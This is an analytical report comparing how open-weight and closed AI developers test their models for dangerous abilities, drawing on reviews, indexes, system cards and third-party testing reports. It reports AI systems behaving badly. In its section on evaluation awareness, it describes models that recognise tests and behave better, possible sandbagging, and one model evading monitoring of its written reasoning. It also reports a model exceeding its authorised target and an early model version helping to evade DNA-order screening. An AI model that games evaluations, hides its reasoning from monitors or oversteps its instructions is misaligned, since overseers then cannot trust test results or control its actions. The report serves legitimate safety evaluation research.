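Judging a model by its marginal risk makes sense for a single release, but the standard becomes more permissive every time a stronger open-weight model comes out.

The two releases show how far the standard can move in less than a year. OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab each concluded that its model added little to the risk from existing open-weight models, yet Inkling is much more capable than gpt-oss-120b. Their developers report that Inkling scored 78% and gpt-oss-120b 62% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. On the text questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic problems, Inkling scored 30% without tools and gpt-oss-120b 15%. The test conditions differed somewhat, and neither benchmark measures danger directly. Both conclusions could still be correct, because other open-weight models had improved in the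 meantime. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, for instance, scored higher than Inkling on both benchmarks.

Hacking ability has improved even faster. As of June 2026, GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking, and it reached step 11 on average in a simulated attack on a company network. The newer Kimi K3 reached step 17, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. The government agencies that ran the test concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gave it access.

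Suppose a developer had an unreleased model that reached step 16. Publishing it would have given attackers a much more capable model to download than GLM-5.2, but the same release would add almost nothing to what they could do with Kimi K3. A cautious developer can therefore find its own release acceptable because a less cautious one went first. If every developer reasons this way, the danger can keep rising even though each decision looks reasonable.

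The comparison also depends on measuring existing models accurately. NIST, the US standards agency, had to estimate Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from one benchmark of 41 tasks, while its estimates for other models used more tests. If a developer overestimates what existing models can do, its own release will look safer than it is.

Wallace and colleagues warn about this gradual rise and recommend considering absolute risk as well. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers regularly review whether the accumulated increase should change the threshold for release. A fixed limit on absolute risk would do more to stop the rise, and OpenAI's first question about gpt-oss provides one in principle. But because OpenAI hasn't published the threshold for High, outsiders cannot check whether it stays the same between releases.

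## Do open-weight and closed developers report different depths of evaluation?

By mid-2026, the leading closed developers were publishing far more about their tests for dangerous abilities than open-weight developers were. This difference is hard to attribute to release model, because the closed developers that report most are large American companies, while most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. However, both Chinese and American open-weight developers have mostly failed to report tests of modified versions of their models, so that gap doesn't follow nationality.

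### What open-weight developers report

*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a review from the American research organisation RAND, has the broadest recent sample, with 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. It argues that most existing evaluation practices suit closed models and miss risks specific to published weights, and it proposes other approaches. Only one family met all four of the approaches it checked for, and most met none.

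The summary labels the four approaches PE1 to PE4 without describing them, so it is hard to judge how demanding the standard is. Most developers met none of the four, not even the easiest. That is a worse result than only one developer meeting all four, which could have happened even if the other 36 had narrowly missed.

Casper and colleagues looked at fewer models and described their method more fully. In October 2025 they ranked organisations by total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. They took the top ten that had released a large general-purpose model that year, chose the most downloaded model or family from each, and read its technical report or model card. For each of five safety measures, they recorded whether the developer had written nothing, one to three sentences, a paragraph, or a whole section or paper.

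| Safety measure | Families that mention it (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering training data for safety | 6 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 |
| Testing modified versions of the model | 1 |
| Staged release | 0 |
| Ways to identify and trace copies of the model | 0 |

Most of the six mentions of training data were short. Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 had one to three sentences each, and only IBM's Granite 3.3 had a dedicated section. Some of the six described data for later safety training rather than the filtering of pretraining data, although filtering is more likely to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. gpt-oss was the only family with tests of modified versions, and its developer mainly sells closed models.

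These results are weak evidence of how thoroughly the ten developers tested their models in general. Casper and colleagues deliberately left out safety measures that work the same way for open and closed models, including ordinary tests in which someone gives the model a prompt and grades its answer. So a developer could have spent months testing its released version for biological and hacking abilities and still have "no mention" in every row. The researchers also didn't count the separate safety filters that Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA had released to go with their models.

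Choosing models by downloads also favours small ones that people can run on cheap hardware. One of the ten, Llada-8B, has about 8 billion weights, compared with roughly 120 billion for the larger gpt-oss model. An expensive attempt to adapt Llada-8B to give weapons advice would probably have been a waste of money. That reason for skipping tests doesn't apply to DeepSeek-R1, which was close to the frontier when it came out and whose documentation mentioned none of the five measures.

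### Safety words in 500 model cards

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covered many more models in much less depth. The researchers took the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026 and searched their cards for keywords based on NIST's list of risks from generative AI. All but two had a card, and 376 (75.2%) had fields specifically about safety. Keywords about information security appeared in the cards of 288 models, and keywords about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in those of 256.

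The amount of safety text depended mainly on who made the model. Model cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many of the keywords, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts, so developers do not seem to write more about safety when more people use a model, even though a missed danger can do more harm in a widely used model.

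Half of the cards contain weapons-related keywords, but this doesn't show that their developers did more testing than the other two reviews suggest, because a keyword count can't distinguish a test result from a disclaimer. A card stating that nobody tested the model for biological risks could be counted the same as one with ten pages of results. Chae and colleagues found that many safety sections warn only in general terms that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing how the developer tested it or what makes its safeguards fail.

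The count can also make a developer look worse than it is. The card on Hugging Face may be a short introduction to a long technical report published elsewhere. Chae and colleagues didn't count Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen, for example, because the Qwen cards don't mention it.

Qwen models account for 96 of the 500 cards (19.2%), so the sample does not represent 500 separate decisions about what to report. If Alibaba reuses a template, one choice about what it includes is counted dozens of times.

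### How much silence can hide

Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing, and that their table is not a scorecard. They suggest the gaps may exist because developers rarely use these measures, because they use them without writing about them, or because effective methods don't exist yet.

The third explanation is plausible for training a model to resist tampering, since the best methods they know of fail after a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. It is less convincing for tests of modified versions, because OpenAI had already run and published such a test, even though these tests are imperfect.

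Some developers may have tested modified versions without reporting it, but most probably didn't run such tests. If half of those who ran them reported them, one report would suggest that about two of the ten families were tested this way. For a majority to have been tested, at least five developers would have had to do expensive work and then leave it out of their documents. Some might have had a reason to omit it, such as a result that looked bad, but they would then have published the weights despite that result.

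If a developer reports no ordinary tests of dangerous abilities, this is weaker evidence that it ran none. These tests cost less, and a developer may run one for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic used CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model tries to reproduce known flaws in real software, to assess the hacking risk of Claude Opus 4.7, and explained what the result meant for the safety of its release. Z.AI reported that its GLM-5 scored 43.2% on the same benchmark but gave no such explanation. It presented the score as evidence of what the model could do, and the Future of Life Institute did not count it as risk assessment.

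### Grades for open-weight and closed models

None of these three reviews includes closed models, so they can't be used to compare the two groups. If researchers applied RAND's four approaches to closed models, many might fail too, because their developers have less reason to follow a standard written for published weights.

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covers nine companies. Its staff collected public documents up to 3 June and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Members of a panel of seven experts graded how well each company had assessed the risks of its current flagship model. They considered the company's tests for dangerous abilities, its elicitation, any human uplift studies, independent review of its evaluations, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report faults.

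| Company | Home country | Flagship model | Weights published? | Risk assessment grade | Published tests for biological and chemical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Opus 4.7 | No | C+ | Detailed |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 | No | C+ | Detailed |
| Google DeepMind | US (parent company) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | C+ | Detailed |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark | No | D+ | Detailed |
| xAI | US | Grok 4.1 | No | D− | Some |
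| Alibaba Cloud | China | Qwen 3.5 Max | No | F | None found |
| DeepSeek | China | V4 | Yes | F | None found |
| Z.AI | China | GLM-5 | Yes | F | No details |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 3 | Yes | F | None found |

All three open-weight models got an F. The closed models' grades ranged from C+ to F, so keeping the weights private doesn't guarantee good reporting. One expert complained of "gaping holes" in xAI's assessment, which included no data on whether Grok could help with AI research.

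The developers at the top and bottom of the table differ greatly in how much they reported. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI described several biology tests, including their sizes and human scores. One test had three questions on each of 52 laboratory procedures, and OpenAI compared the model with 12 PhD holders. Anthropic had nine biologists and two chemists try to get dangerous help from Claude Opus 4.7, and also tested helpful-only versions. For DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral Large 3, the institute's staff wrote only "Not Mentioned" under both biological and hacking risks.

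Z.AI may have tested GLM-5 more thoroughly than its F suggests. The company answered the survey, and the institute recorded that the released version of GLM-5 had gone through the final round of safety evaluations. The institute found no details of the biological or chemical tests in that round.

The institute acknowledges that its staff often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. The grades also involve much judgement, because the experts could weigh the six kinds of evidence however they liked. Small differences between companies therefore mean little, but the gap between several detailed tests and none is too big for the weighting to explain.

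Even the leading companies' evaluations fell short of thorough. According to the institute, no company had run a human uplift study on its flagship model in the index, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its evaluations.

### Results with and without safeguards

Some closed developers publish detailed results from tests run only with safeguards or only without them. Tests without safeguards show what the model can do, while tests with them show how much of that an ordinary user can get. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) compared which of these results developers had reported for several older models. The team works at FAR.AI, one of the outside testers of Inkling.

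| Model | Release model | Results reported |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | Closed | With and without safeguards |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 | Closed | Without safeguards only |
| Google Gemini 1.5 | Closed | With safeguards only |
| Meta Llama 3.1 | Open-weight | A general statement that tests found no "meaningful uplift" |
| Alibaba Qwen-2.5 | Open-weight | Basic results with safeguards only |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open-weight | None |

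The sample is small and covers models from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have changed their practices since. Bowen and colleagues also criticised OpenAI for not yet publishing a system card for o3, although OpenAI had published one in April, three months before their article appeared. The comparison is still useful because both groups were assessed on the same question.

Their small experiment helps explain why the missing results matter more for open-weight models. On a set of chemistry questions related to weapons, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% correctly. When the researchers rewrote the questions as plainly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with about half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. With both models closed, o1 was therefore much safer. If OpenAI had published the weights of both, most of that difference could have disappeared as soon as someone trained away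 o1's refusals.

For an open-weight model, evaluation results without safeguards matter more than results with them. None of the three open-weight developers had published results without safeguards in any detail, while two of the three closed developers had.

Meta has since started to report risk both with and without safeguards for a closed model, Muse Spark. It concluded that the model reached its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards, and that safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower", a level at which its policy allows release. Meta could count on those safeguards because it controls the service. If it had published the weights, the result without safeguards would have been the relevant one. Equally deep testing would therefore have supported releasing the model as a closed service but not as open weights.

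### A comparison that favours open-weight developers

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also compares the two groups. It rates how much companies disclose about their flagship models, including the data and computing power that went into them. The five open-weight developers (AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta) had a higher average score than the eight closed ones, both overall and in every area.

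But Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, the best-known of the five, all scored in the bottom half, so the high average must come mostly from AI21 Labs and IBM. This pattern fits Chae and colleagues' finding that documentation depends on the developer.

The index is consistent with the Future of Life Institute's grades, because a company can be very open about where its training data came from and still do little testing. But it weakens the explanation that open-weight developers are simply secretive or bad at paperwork. IBM evidently writes a lot about its models, including the only full section on safe training data in Casper and colleagues' sample, yet it did not report testing modified versions of Granite. When a company documents this much, a test it doesn't report is more likely to be one it didn't run.

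The two indexes also classify companies differently. The transparency index lists Alibaba as a developer with an open-weight flagship. A month earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) had recorded that Alibaba kept its frontier model closed and published the weights of the less advanced Qwen3 family. Since many companies now release both open-weight and closed models, comparing models makes more sense than comparing companies.

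### Country, size and capability

#### Country

The institute's risk assessment grades track a company's country more closely than its release model. All five American-owned companies got at least a D−, and the other four got an F. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max is closed, but it got the same F as the open-weight models from DeepSeek and Z.AI.

Nine companies are too few to settle the question, especially since none of the American companies had an open-weight flagship in the index. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so any sample of leading models will have a similar problem.

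Casper and colleagues' ten model families are more helpful here because all of them are open-weight and half come from American companies. Documentation for all five American families included information about choosing training data for safety. Of the other five families, four Chinese and one South Korean, only Qwen3 had such documentation. Since the release model is the same for all ten, it can't explain this difference.

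Among these developers, only OpenAI mentioned tests of modified versions. Google, IBM, Microsoft and NVIDIA didn't, and neither did the Asian developers. So nationality may explain much of the gap in general safety reporting, but it doesn't explain why tests of modified versions are so rare.

The national difference may arise partly because companies report to different audiences. The Future of Life Institute says that Chinese rules require security assessments and filings with regulators before launch, while public voluntary commitments are more common in the United States. A Chinese developer might therefore have given officials test results that no outside reviewer can see. However, the institute found no binding national rule in China on assessing the most severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, so those filings may not cover them. Weak reporting also isn't confined to China,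 since Mistral received an F.

#### Size

Company size doesn't predict the grades very well. Alibaba, one of the world's largest technology companies, got an F, although it could clearly afford to test its flagship model and publish a summary. Anthropic was among the leaders. Thinking Machines Lab, which is far smaller than Google, reported tests of Inkling with its refusals suppressed.

#### Capability

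The argument that open-weight models may need less testing because they are less capable has weakened as the gap with closed models has narrowed. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. Hedlin cites a July estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking ability.

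These estimates use different methods, and none of them measures how much a model helps with biological weapons. But a model that is three months behind can do roughly what the best closed model could do three months earlier, and the developers of the leading closed models thought that level of ability warranted many pages of tests. Attackers could also use the open-weight model without working filters. Being slightly behind might justify somewhat less testing, but it doesn't justify publishing no tests. Lower capability is a much better reason for publishing no tests of the many small models in the Hugging Face samples.

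OpenAI and Google each release both open-weight and closed models, so comparing models within either company holds the developer's country and size constant. OpenAI ran a worst-case fine-tuning test on its open-weight gpt-oss. Google published detailed risk tests for the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro but, according to Casper and colleagues, had mentioned no tests of modified versions of the open-weight Gemma 3. The difference between the two companies' open-weight releases suggests that release model alone doesn't determine how much a developer tests.

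### Does testing after release make up for it?

Supporters of open weights argue that developers' own reports are the wrong way to judge how thoroughly a model is evaluated, because anyone can test the model once it is released. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, for example, argues that a broad community can study a published model, find its weaknesses and build protections. NVIDIA has an interest in the outcome because it publishes open-weight models and sells the chips that run them, but part of the argument is clearly right.

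Outside researchers can do far more with a model's weights than with a chat window. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed how researchers use open and closed models. Those using closed models did little beyond sending prompts and studying the answers. Most studies that retrained a model or examined its internal workings needed the weights. Any competent group can therefore run tests on an open-weight model that a closed developer might allow only a few chosen partners to run, and can publish the results without permission.

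Outside researchers seem to pay much more attention to some models than to others, so a less popular model could go largely unexamined. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the models that appear in research papers. Among 2026 papers that used a single model family, 44% used an open-weight one. Qwen alone appeared in 22% of these papers, Gemma in 1.9% and gpt-oss in 0.7%. These figures include every kind of research, though, and a paper that uses Qwen to summarise documents doesn't test whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

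Casper and colleagues report that several major open-weight developers don't consistently protect good-faith safety researchers from legal action, and that some create legal or technical obstacles to their research.

The main weakness of the argument is that finding a dangerous ability in an open-weight model after release doesn't protect anyone from the copies already in circulation. Outsiders who find one can still warn governments and the people who might be attacked, and the developer can take more care with the next version. These benefits may be large when a developer releases a new version every few months.

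Open-weight developers may have less access to outside testing before release, when it can still influence the decision to publish a model. The US government has a voluntary programme for reviewing models for safety, but it apparently excludes open-weight models, including American ones, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). The government has disclosed little about the programme, but if MacCarthy is right, some open-weight models lack this outside testing because of government policy, not because their developers refused it.

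## What do the model cards of late 2026 show?

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released new models every few weeks and still published detailed safety tests. SecureBio spent more than twice as long testing OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as it had spent on GPT-5.5 in the spring. But GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, which makes even a large number of good results less reassuring. The Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model was still very good at hacking.

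### The newest cards from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers two models released on 17 November: GPT-6.2 Astra, for the hardest work, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 eight days earlier. Both are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

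The table draws on SecureBio's account of its tests and on two reviews from a long series about system cards: Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Main risk areas | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI self-improvement, alignment | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI research, alignment |
| Developer's conclusion | "Critical" for hacking, "High" for biology and chemistry and for self-improvement | Below the second biology threshold; low risk from misalignment |
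| Effort to bring out abilities | Multi-step biology tasks as well as questions | Expert teams worked with the model on two research tasks |
| Tests with fewer safeguards | One version had no biological safeguards at all | Mythos itself has looser safeguards than the public version |
| Outside testers | SecureBio, UK AI Security Institute, Sequitur Research | METR, UK AI Security Institute |
| One result | 61% on a virology test, against 21.6% for human experts | Graders thought the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model |

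In July, none of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models had reached Critical, the company's highest risk level. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that they could find flaws in software but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by themselves. None of them reached High for self-improvement either, and GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to reach that level. Two of the three ratings therefore rose within about four months, so a safety case that relied on the July results would have been badly out of date by November.

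The three areas that OpenAI rates do not include manipulation, which is one of the four risks in the European Commission's Code of Practice. Anthropic does test for it. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released in September, describes a test of how well the model could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. The helpful-only version that Anthropic tested did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1.

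OpenAI also had time to try new kinds of test. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several from the card's 16 pages on biology. In one, Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that its results will support a hypothesis. Seven academics supplied 21 unpublished results, so the model could not have learned the answers in training. In another, Sequitur Research tested how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could carry out alone, with harmless organisms in place of dangerous ones.

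These tests are exploratory, and with only 21 results, a modest difference between two models could be due to chance. But a developer in a hurry would be expected to drop such tests first, and OpenAI included them about ten weeks after launching GPT-6 Astra.

### An outside test that changed GPT-6.2 Astra

According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received the model on 26 October and sent OpenAI its first findings on 30 October. It received updated launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

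SecureBio therefore had 18 days, or about 15 working days, compared with the 8 days listed for GPT-5.5 in April. The two figures may not count exactly the same things, but they show no sign that OpenAI's faster releases reduced SecureBio's testing time. SecureBio still had less than the 20 business days in the European Code, and it had the launch candidates for only one week of that time.

The testers also had unusually good access. They could compare several versions of the model with the same weights but different safeguards. One had every safeguard that public users would face. Another kept the model's own training to refuse but lacked the classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous biology requests. A third, which SecureBio calls "railfree", had neither. By comparing them, testers can distinguish what the model can do, what it is willing to do and what the surrounding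 system blocks.

SecureBio found no large gain in ability. The version without classifiers scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the virology test and slightly higher on another test about human pathogens. It scored lower on tests of molecular biology and of highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio left refused questions out of these scores.

Companies that make DNA to order screen the orders for dangerous sequences. The important finding came from a test in which SecureBio asks a model to help get around that screening. With the classifiers off, GPT-6 Astra and other earlier models had refused every time, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests. In some cases it swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one before continuing, but SecureBio warns that the advice might still work on the original. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI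 supplied a new version that refused every request.

Ordinary users would have been protected even without the correction, because the full set of safeguards blocked all these requests throughout. The model's own refusals matter if someone gets past the classifiers or if a trusted customer has permission to switch them off.

GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on this test, and its successor scored close to zero about ten weeks later. This is the best evidence in any of the recent cards against reusing old test results. OpenAI's tests also found that both GPT-6.2 models had become easier to trick into giving harmful help, and the company adjusted what they refuse.

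SecureBio's early reporting also mattered. It shared preliminary findings 18 days before launch. Its final report came with only one full working day left, which would have left OpenAI almost no time to retrain and retest. A tester with a short deadline may do more good by sending a rough warning in the first week than by sending a polished report in the third.

The same fault would have been much more serious in an open-weight model because, without the developer's classifiers, every user would have had roughly the version that refused 2.1% of requests.

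### Three Anthropic cards in ten weeks

Anthropic published full system cards on 1 September, 22 September and 9 November. The first, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, covers the model that version 5.2 replaced, and the second covers Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic does not write each safety argument from scratch, which a developer could hardly do at this pace.

Anthropic ran a wide range of new tests on Opus 5.5 but judged many of the results by comparison with Mythos 5.1. The company distinguishes CB-1, the ability to help make known chemical or biological weapons, from CB-2, the ability to help make new ones. It concluded that Opus 5.5 had reached only CB-1, partly because the model differed little from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic referred to a report from August for the risk of misalignment.

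This is a milder form of reuse than skipping tests, since Anthropic had fresh results for the new model and carried over only the judgement about what they mean. If that judgement was slightly wrong in August, each later card contains the same mistake.

The biology exercise for Mythos 5.2 shows how this could go wrong. Expert teams used the model on two tasks, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths, with 16 participants in each. Thirteen participants in the virus task and 14 in the rare earths task said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days. The estimate for Opus 5.5, seven weeks earlier, was 8.4 days.

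Anthropic still concluded that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2. No report in the exercise had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also relied on literature that was only loosely relevant, and it overestimated how new its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that nobody outside Anthropic can tell what number would have changed it. Mowshowitz expects small increases to continue until a model crosses the threshold, and doubts that this method will predict when that happens.

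Opus and Mythos belong to different product lines, so the near-doubling does not measure one model's progress over seven weeks. Both figures are also graders' estimates, which are weaker evidence than a human uplift study would provide. Still, if 15 days is acceptable, readers could reasonably ask whether 30 would be.

A second dispute concerns AI research. In September, Anthropic reported that its internal measures did not show AI doubling the pace of its development in a sustained way. In early November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not reach the relevant threshold, and Mowshowitz objects strongly to that decision. METR's estimate is weak evidence that the threshold has not been reached, because 1.9 is just short of doubling and the range extends to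 3.

In both cases Anthropic published enough for outsiders to disagree with it, which is more than many developers do. The weak point is how Anthropic got from the results to its decision, and longer testing would not fix that.

### Why a model that recognises tests weakens them

OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. It behaved as if it knew it was being tested, for example by discussing in its written reasoning how a grader would judge an answer. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of being tested, sometimes without writing it down. The signs testers can see therefore probably understate evaluation awareness.

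A model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. This can happen without a secret plan, because training rewards models for satisfying graders, and a model may simply have learned to look for what graders reward.

Hundreds of tests are less likely than one to miss a fault, unless they all share the same flaw. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks, and testers give it 300 tasks. If it behaves the same way in tests, the chance that they see no misbehaviour is about 0.2%, so a clean record would be strong evidence that the model's true rate is below 2%. Now suppose it recognises 95% of the tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only 15 of the 300 tasks then measure its normal behaviour, and the chance of a clean record rises to 74%. If it recognises every test, running more of them provides no further evidence about its normal behaviour.

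One of OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret for this reason. After an incident involving Hugging Face, the company built a test of whether a model will exceed its instructions when it faces a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reported in its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, had gone beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and that the new model never had. GPT-6 Astra may behave much better, or it may have been better at spotting the test, since an impossible task with a tempting forbidden way out looks a lot like one.

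Awareness of being tested can also affect tests of ability, since a model might deliberately do badly to seem less dangerous (sandbagging). GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's biology tests, and Mowshowitz mentions sandbagging as a possible reason. SecureBio's mixed results are equally consistent with ordinary variation between versions, and neither source presents evidence that the model held back.

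Monitoring a model's written reasoning is one of the main ways to catch such behaviour, but OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded this monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra did in at least some tests. Mowshowitz accepts that, for now, monitors that see both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage.

#### Testing on real conversations

Developers can reduce the problem by making tests harder to tell from real use. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations between users and GPT-5.5, removed the last reply from each, and had the new model write a new one. Another program checked the new replies for forbidden content. Because the conversations were real, they contained few clues that this was a test.

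OpenAI predicted from this that the new model would break its rules about as often as the old one. It expected forbidden sexual content to rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses about mental health to fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. To check the method, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 in the same way and compared the results with GPT-5.5's actual behavior. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2.

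That is accurate enough to be useful for common problems, but the method replaces only one reply, so it would miss trouble that develops over a long task. It also provides little evidence about attempts to make a weapon, because very few ordinary conversations involve one. OpenAI applied the method only to Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models.

The method requires many recent conversations, which a company gets by running a popular service. An open-weight developer that also hosts its models, as many do, could use the method, but one that only publishes weights would have to buy or borrow the data. This gives closed developers an advantage in testing that comes directly from their release model and grows as they gain users.

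#### Tests that do not depend on the model's honesty

Some tests are less affected by a model's awareness that it is being tested. A model can pretend not to know something to appear harmless, so low scores on tests of dangerous abilities are open to doubt. High scores are believable because a model cannot fake a successful attack.

Searches for ways around the safeguards are also fairly robust, because their success depends on what the model actually produces. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time on the A100, an older AI chip, running automatic searches of this kind for GPT-5.6. With 10,000 of these chips, that would take about three days, so even a search of this size fits into a short release cycle.

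### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the missing cyberattack material

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit the model's hacking ability. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

These figures are more informative than most of what Casper and colleagues found in open-weight documentation. Moonshot measured the effect of its safeguard, and the result was unfavorable. Removing the material doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but erased only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model.

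The small effect is not very surprising, because hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, such as reading unfamiliar code, noticing mistakes and trying things until one works. A developer cannot remove those skills without making the model far less useful to its customers. Removing dangerous knowledge may work better in biology, where some of it is more specialised and plays little part in everyday work.

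One advantage of removing training material over training a model to refuse is that an attacker has to teach the model what it never learned, not just undo its refusals. This may not be difficult for hacking, since many guides and examples are public and the model could also look them up during an attack.

The 81% therefore measures the model as Moonshot released it. A tester would need to train a copy on the missing material to find out how dangerous others could make it, as OpenAI did with hacking exercises for gpt-oss. If the score returned to 90% after a few days of cheap training, removing the material would have protected people only from attackers who didn't retrain the model.

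Moonshot released the model on 23 October and, according to Raschka, published the weights on 4 November. That gave Moonshot 12 days to find problems while it could still withhold the weights.

### Comparing models from the same company

Even within one company, the open-weight model is usually older or smaller than the closed one, which limits what a comparison can show.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI gave SecureBio versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer safeguards, but its worst-case fine-tuning test of gpt-oss went further.

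The results OpenAI required for release differed even more. It published gpt-oss after concluding that the model stayed below High even in that test. It released GPT-6.2 Astra although the model was at High in biology and Critical in hacking, because it relied on safeguards to contain those capabilities. By the standard it applied to gpt-oss, OpenAI could not have published the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra.

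So the two release models call for different kinds of depth. The decision to release gpt-oss depended almost entirely on measuring its ability correctly, whereas everyone already agreed that GPT-6.2 Astra was dangerously capable, so that decision depended on whether its safeguards would hold. Safeguard tests take up much of OpenAI's recent cards, and they would be irrelevant to an open-weight model, whose users can remove the safeguards. A shorter card for an open-weight model therefore doesn't necessarily mean shallower testing, provided it covers the worst case.

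#### Google and Alibaba

The gap between Google's reporting on Gemini 3.1 Pro and on the open-weight Gemma 3 may have causes other than release model. Gemma 3 came out in March 2025, well before Gemini 3.1 Pro, and was much less capable. Google may have improved its reporting in the meantime, or it may have seen little danger in a small model.

Alibaba is harder to learn from because it now reserves its best models for its own service. *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (Bloomberg, 2026) reported in mid-November that the company had launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights. *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (TechNode, 2026) reported that by early December Alibaba had published the weights of a smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B. The name indicates 35 billion weights, of which the model uses about 3 billion at a time.

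Alibaba published no risk tests for the closed Qwen 3.5 Max, which suggests that keeping control of the weights did not lead it to report more. This omission is harder to excuse than lighter testing of the small model, which would be easy to defend.

DeepSeek adopted a policy in December that requires testing open-weight candidates without the safeguards of its hosted service.

#### Meta

Meta may soon provide the cleanest comparison between open and closed models. Its Muse Spark 1.1 is closed, and in August 2026 MacCarthy reported that the company planned to release the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2. The two would share a developer, a country and probably much of their training, and would be close in age and ability.

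Meta would have to justify an open-weight release of version 1.2, because it relied on safeguards to bring the original Muse Spark below its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and people who download the new version could remove those safeguards. Unless the new version is less capable in those areas, Meta would need to show that its safeguards survive tampering, which no developer has yet done convincingly, or change the standard. It could also argue that rival open-weight models already carry the same risk.

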